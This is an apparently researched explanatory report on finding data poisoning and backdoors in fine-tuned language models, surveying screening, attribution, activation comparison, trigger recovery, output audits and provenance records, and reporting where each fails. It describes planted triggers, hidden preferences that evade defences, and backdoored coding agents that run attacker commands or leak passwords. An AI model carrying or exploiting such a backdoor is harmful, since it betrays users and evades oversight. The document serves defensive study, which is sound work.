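Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. The hidden preferences planted by Phantom Transfer also survived all 11 data-level defences that Draganov and colleagues tested.

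Other checks compare examples with one another. Software that finds near-copies will catch poison made by rewording a few originals. A developer can also count, for each word in the prompts, how often the responses to prompts containing it have some unusual property, such as being in a different language from the question. The trigger name in the German example would stand out because all 250 prompts that contain it have German answers, but only if the developer had thought to measure the language.

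A source check groups the pairs by contributor. If one contributor wrote 300 pairs, including all the poisoned ones, a reviewer who read ten of that contributor's pairs would see about eight German answers to English questions. Ten pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset would include no poisoned pairs 95% of the time. The check requires knowing who wrote each pair. It can also miss a backdoor, because Clarke and colleagues found that a batch that seems harmless alone can still create one when combined with the rest of the dataset.

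### Attribution and the training run

Attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. It needs the dataset, the model's weights (ideally saved at several points in training) and a set of responses that show the behaviour. A simple version computes

influence of example z ≈ η (G_b · g_z), added up over the updates that included z

where η is the learning rate, g_z is the gradient of the loss on example z, and G_b is the gradient of the loss on the responses that show the behaviour. A positive score means that training on z made the behaviour more likely. This is the product that Zhan and colleagues used to predict how clean training changes a backdoor, applied here to one example at a time. More elaborate methods, called influence functions, also estimate how the rest of the data would pull the weights back.

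In the two-number model, a defender can find the poisoned pairs without knowing the trigger, but must first guess that the planted behaviour is answering in German. The defender then scores each example by how much it pushes up b, the general tendency to answer in German. At the start of training, each poisoned pair pushes b up by 0.995 and each clean pair pushes it down by 0.005, so the poisoned pairs all rank at the top.

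Scores from real models are much noisier. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Riedl (2026) traced two kinds of reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model back to its pretraining text. Scores for single documents were too noisy to show which parts of the text supported which ability, so Riedl added them up over 576 combinations of format and topic. Making the model forget high-scoring topics lowered its performance on the matching benchmark more than making it forget randomly chosen text. A developer could add up scores by data supplier in the same way.

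Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether the pretraining examples that influence functions rank highly are relevant to the model's output. On average they were, but the kind and proportion of relevant examples varied with the phenomenon studied, model size and the method.

The scores may also apply only to the training run that produced them. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, fine-tuned models on lists of random numbers and estimated how far each number pushed the model towards naming a certain animal as its favourite. They then trained again from the original model, using the scores to choose which numbers to leave out of the loss. This changed which animal the model named, so the scores reflected a real effect. But the numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between runs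 that differed only in random seed or data order.

Attribution usually estimates the effect of removing a few examples. Engels and Nanda point out that this fails when many different parts of the dataset can each produce the behaviour, because removing any one part changes nothing. This would explain the results of their Gemini study. Replacing the 734 answers in 10,000 that mentioned a date removed the date confusion, and replacing the 540 that involved roleplay removed the blackmail, but deleting those examples removed neither behaviour. Replacement is also a larger change than deletion, so its effect is easier to measure.

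Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested both approaches on the Phantom Transfer data in their November 2026 post *GhostBusters*. Their method GradDiff looks for the poisoned trait without needing a description of it. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that GradDiff returned the themes of British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. These are close enough to the four targets (the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Reagan and Stalin) for a developer to know where to look.

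The replacement experiments assumed that the defender already knew the target. Each of the 4,000 poisoned responses had a clean counterpart, and the researchers replaced the 1% that a method ranked as most responsible. Before replacement, the trained model mentioned the target 63% of the time. The table gives the figures from Barlark's summary.

| How the researchers chose the 1% to replace | Mention rate after training |
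|---|---|
| SwapMagic, their new attribution method | 31% |
| MAGIC, an existing attribution method | 37% |
| A judge model | 54% |
| At random | 61% |

If these figures are right, replacing about 40 well-chosen responses halved the effect, and attribution found examples that a judge model missed when reading the text. But a real defender has no clean counterpart for each poisoned response and may not know the target. Gemma 3 12B was also both teacher and student in this experiment. According to the summary, Rosser and colleagues call the test unrealistically favourable and report negative preliminary results in more realistic settings. The methods were also slow and expensive to run.

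The training loss, which every developer already records, gives little warning, as the *SilentCall* runs showed.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A defender who lacks the training data may still have the original model to compare with the fine-tuned one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on the same 10,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's internal state in a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences over all the texts. This gives one vector per position, which measures how fine-tuning shifted the model on text unrelated to its training.

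The researchers then interpreted the vectors in two ways. One technique lists the words that the model most associates with a vector. The other, called steering, adds the vector to the model's internal state while it writes, which exaggerates what the model learned in training. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Its vector produced the words "cat" and "kitty", and steering made its joke about a barista mention "cozy cat coffee".

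To measure how useful the results were, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the training had been for. The test covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts, and the others had learned to give bad advice, express a love of cats or play a word-guessing game.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send to both versions | Broad aim identified | Most details identified |
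|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The traces seem to come from narrow training. When every example concerns the same subject, the model can lower its loss by keeping that subject slightly active all the time. When Minder and colleagues removed this constant shift, the fine-tuned models predicted their training data less well, and two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better. Broad chat training left little or no trace, and adding unrelated text to the training data made the traces much weaker.

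This limits what the method can find in an ordinary SFT dataset, where a few hundred poisoned pairs are mixed with tens of thousands on other subjects. Also, none of the 33 models had a backdoor with a separate trigger. In the two-number model, a shift on unrelated text reflects b, the general tendency, while a well-hidden backdoor depends almost entirely on w.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, made the comparison at the finer scale of individual neurons. They compared each neuron, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state whenever it is active, with the same neuron in the original model. They applied this method to models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, and report that it helps an auditor find hidden behaviours from the weights.

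Comparing a model with its earlier version is less useful when the two differ for a known reason, because a backdoor added at the same time would be one change among many. For example, more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a public repository, have "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has altered their weights to stop them refusing requests.

In *Ghost Hunt*, a post of November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off such backdoors without finding them first. They took 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters and steered each along a direction built from six general questions, taken from an earlier Anthropic post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. This worked no better than steering in random directions, and no single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from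 the trigger worked better, but building it requires already knowing the trigger. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. The experiment concerns removal, and a direction that fails to suppress a backdoor might still help to detect one.

Another approach is to look for the trigger in the model itself. Models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so a method from Bullwinkel and colleagues' *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) draws a large amount of text out of the model, collects the strings that recur, and tests whether any of them changes the model's attention and output probabilities as a trigger would. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran this method on four models with explicit triggers. It flagged two and ranked the true trigger first in both. It flagged none of 18 models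 whose planted behaviour depended on the kind of task, because there was no string to recover.

### Testing the outputs

Ordinary evaluation gives a model a set of prompts and scores the responses. It can reveal a backdoor only if some of the prompts contain the trigger. Suppose that the trigger appears in 1 of every 100,000 prompts that users send. A test of n prompts drawn from the same traffic then includes the trigger at least once with probability

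1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

| Prompts in the test | Chance that at least one contains the trigger |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% |
| 300,000 | 95.0% |

Even when a 1,000-prompt test includes the trigger, the tester still has to notice one odd response, which changes the average score by at most 0.1 percentage points. If none of the 1,000 responses shows the behaviour, the tester can be 95% confident only that it appears on fewer than about 0.3% of prompts, a limit 300 times the trigger's frequency of 0.001% in this example.

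A service that handles a million prompts a day would receive the same trigger about ten times a day. An attacker who knows the trigger can also use it at will, so its rarity among ordinary users does not make the backdoor any safer. The calculation also overstates a tester's chance of finding the trigger, because it assumes that test prompts resemble real ones. A benchmark of exam questions, for example, would never contain a trigger such as a company's name in a file path.

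Detection is more likely when the trigger is a whole kind of task, such as writing a short poem, and the tester can also query the model from before fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues built an audit for this case. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks, plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples from another task. The poisoned responses all contained text the attacker had chosen, such as a place name or a sentence. The auditor knew neither the task nor the planted text, but had a list of 141 possible tasks with up to 30 prompts for each.

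The audit first looks for tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. The original model writes up to 64 tokens in response to each prompt, and both models then read this same text and give their probabilities for the next token at every position. The auditor measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, p and q, by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½ (p + q)

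KL(p ‖ m) is the average of log(p/m) over tokens, weighted by p. The divergence is 0 when the models give every token the same probability and about 0.69 nats when they have no possible token in common. The auditor averages the divergence over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages. The audit needs only the five most likely tokens at each position, so it can work through many commercial interfaces.

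Harmless training also changes a model's probabilities, so the audit then samples 90 responses from each model on each of the three tasks. It looks for words or short phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses but in none of the original model's. If it finds one, it reports the task and the phrase.

| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models tested | 108 | 108 |
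| Poisoned task among the three selected | 73 | 81 |
| Poisoned task correctly reported | 56 | 61 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

Most of the attacks the audit missed were weak. In 53 of the Llama models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses on the poisoned task, and the audit reported the right task for 45 of them. It did so for 11 of the 55 models with weaker attacks. In a larger set of 30 clean models, it wrongly flagged one, because fine-tuning on dialogue summaries had taught that model to write "make sure" repeatedly.

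The audit depends on having the poisoned task on its list. When Sun and colleagues removed that task, the audit reported 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. It was also less accurate when the clean data covered more tasks, as real SFT mixes do. It was correct for eight of 12 models with 20 clean tasks, but for at most two with 40 or 100. Keeping ten tasks instead of three restored the eight correct reports, but required 3.3 times as much text generation. Examining all 141 tasks was worse, because the audit then wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

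Access to the weights did not improve the audit. When the researchers ranked tasks by the change in the model's final internal states, the poisoned task came in the top three for only 25 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 73 when they used output probabilities. Comparing each model with clean models fine-tuned on the same task put the poisoned task in the top three every time. But with this comparison, harmless training on a task could rank it just as high, and a real auditor would rarely have such clean models.

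### Provenance and what it costs

Most of these checks require the original model, the training data, or a record of where each example came from (its provenance), so a developer has to keep these from the start. The provenance record should name each example's writer or teacher model, the source dataset and its exact version, and the filters the developer applied. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, identifies the version more reliably than the dataset's name because any change to the file changes the code.

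*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), an article from Microsoft's security researchers, treats poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints as supply-chain attacks, which can make a coding agent run an attacker's commands. The usual precautions for third-party software therefore apply to both. A company should fix the exact version it uses, check that the file it received is the one the supplier published, and repeat its tests on every new version. The table gives rough costs for a dataset of 50,000 pairs and a model with 8 billion parameters.

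| Measure | What it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source label and checksum for each pair | Tracing and removing one supplier's examples | A few megabytes of storage, plus staff time |
| Copy of the model before each training stage | Checkpoint comparison and task-level audits | About 16 gigabytes per copy |
| Task-level audit of three tasks | Finding content tied to a common task | About 14 minutes on one H100 processor to sample the responses |
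| Training with a suspicious batch, without it, and with new responses | Measuring the batch's effect in the full mix | Three training runs and a second teacher model |

The audit figure assumes that sampling from the original model takes 2.27 minutes per task, the time Sun and colleagues measured for the fine-tuned model. Storing records is cheap, but the work of keeping them accurate as datasets pass from one group to another costs more. Records are also much easier to make at the time than to reconstruct later, when a contributor may have left or an online dataset may have disappeared.

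Provenance records are useful mainly after a problem is discovered. If a developer learns that one contributor was hostile, it can find that contributor's pairs, identify every model trained on them, and retrain from a copy saved before the pairs entered the data. The records do not show that data is safe. A checksum proves only that a file has not changed since the checksum was computed, so a dataset poisoned before then will pass.

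A company can also limit the damage from an undetected backdoor by restricting what the model can access. For example, a coding agent that cannot read passwords or connect to unknown addresses cannot send those passwords to an attacker, even if it was trained to. These restrictions also prevent the agent from doing legitimate work that needs such access, or make it wait for a person's approval.
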